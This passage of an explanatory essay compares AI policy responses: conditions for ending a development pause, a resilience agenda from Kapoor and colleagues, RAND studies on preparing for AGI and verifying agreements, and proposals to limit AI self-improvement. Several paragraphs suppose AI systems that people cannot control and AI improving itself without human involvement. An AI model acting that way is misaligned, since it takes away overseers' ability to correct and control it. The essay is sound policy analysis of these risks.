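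Extending a pause announced for 2027 indefinitely would have serious drawbacks, so its supporters also need to say what would end it. Christiano's condition is based on safety rather than a date, so it fits Mowshowitz's second test better than a fixed one-year pause would, but somebody would have to decide when alignment and security were good enough.

### Resilience when change comes slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization with a different priority in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the AI Futures forecast. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organizations can change limits the effect on society. They want a broad set of defenses and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected.

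This view goes back to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. Those technologies also transformed society, but Narayanan and Kapoor call them "normal" because they were tools, not a new kind of independent being.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to making it the main way to keep people safe and to protecting existing institutions from any change. In medicine, for example, AI may discover drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. Supporters of rapid progress may overlook that delay, and their opponents may treat it as settling the debate. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to speed up drug testing without making it less safe.

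Studies for RAND have recommended similar preparations for governments. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to prepare for dangers on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), however its development unfolds. They propose neither racing to build AGI nor restricting the pace of development. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that countries that handle accidents, misuse and disruption well may have a competitive advantage in the long run, because these problems reduce what a country gains from AI.

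Another RAND paper recommends spending now to keep options open. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, it calls for technology to verify international agreements, better information on other countries' AI systems, and emergency plans. Verification technology is also useful for a later pause, because a government that can't check whether others have stopped has little reason to stop first.

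Resilience appeals to people who don't trust any forecast, because much of it is useful across many possible arrival dates. But it would help less if AI arrived early, because work such as reforming drug trials or retraining government staff takes years. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 and quickly leads to systems that people can't control, most of that work will be unfinished. Kapoor and colleagues would reply that even very capable AI will take time to change the world. Their disagreement with the AI Futures Project is therefore partly about what happens after the arrival date, and better forecasts of that date wouldn't settle it.

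The two sides disagree less about self-improving AI. Narayanan doubts that automating every separate task in AI research would cause a sudden jump in progress, because people would still do the work that is hard to define as a task. He points to software engineering, where AI writes nearly all the code at many companies but has not replaced the engineers. Yet he thinks AI improving itself with no people involved could end human control, and that regulating this process would be better than limiting computing power. Amodei proposes a speed limit on the same process, although he expects much faster progress than Narayanan does. Such a limit would do little harm if Narayanan's forecast is right, because companies would still need people for their research, and it could delay the most dangerous step if the AI Futures forecast is right.
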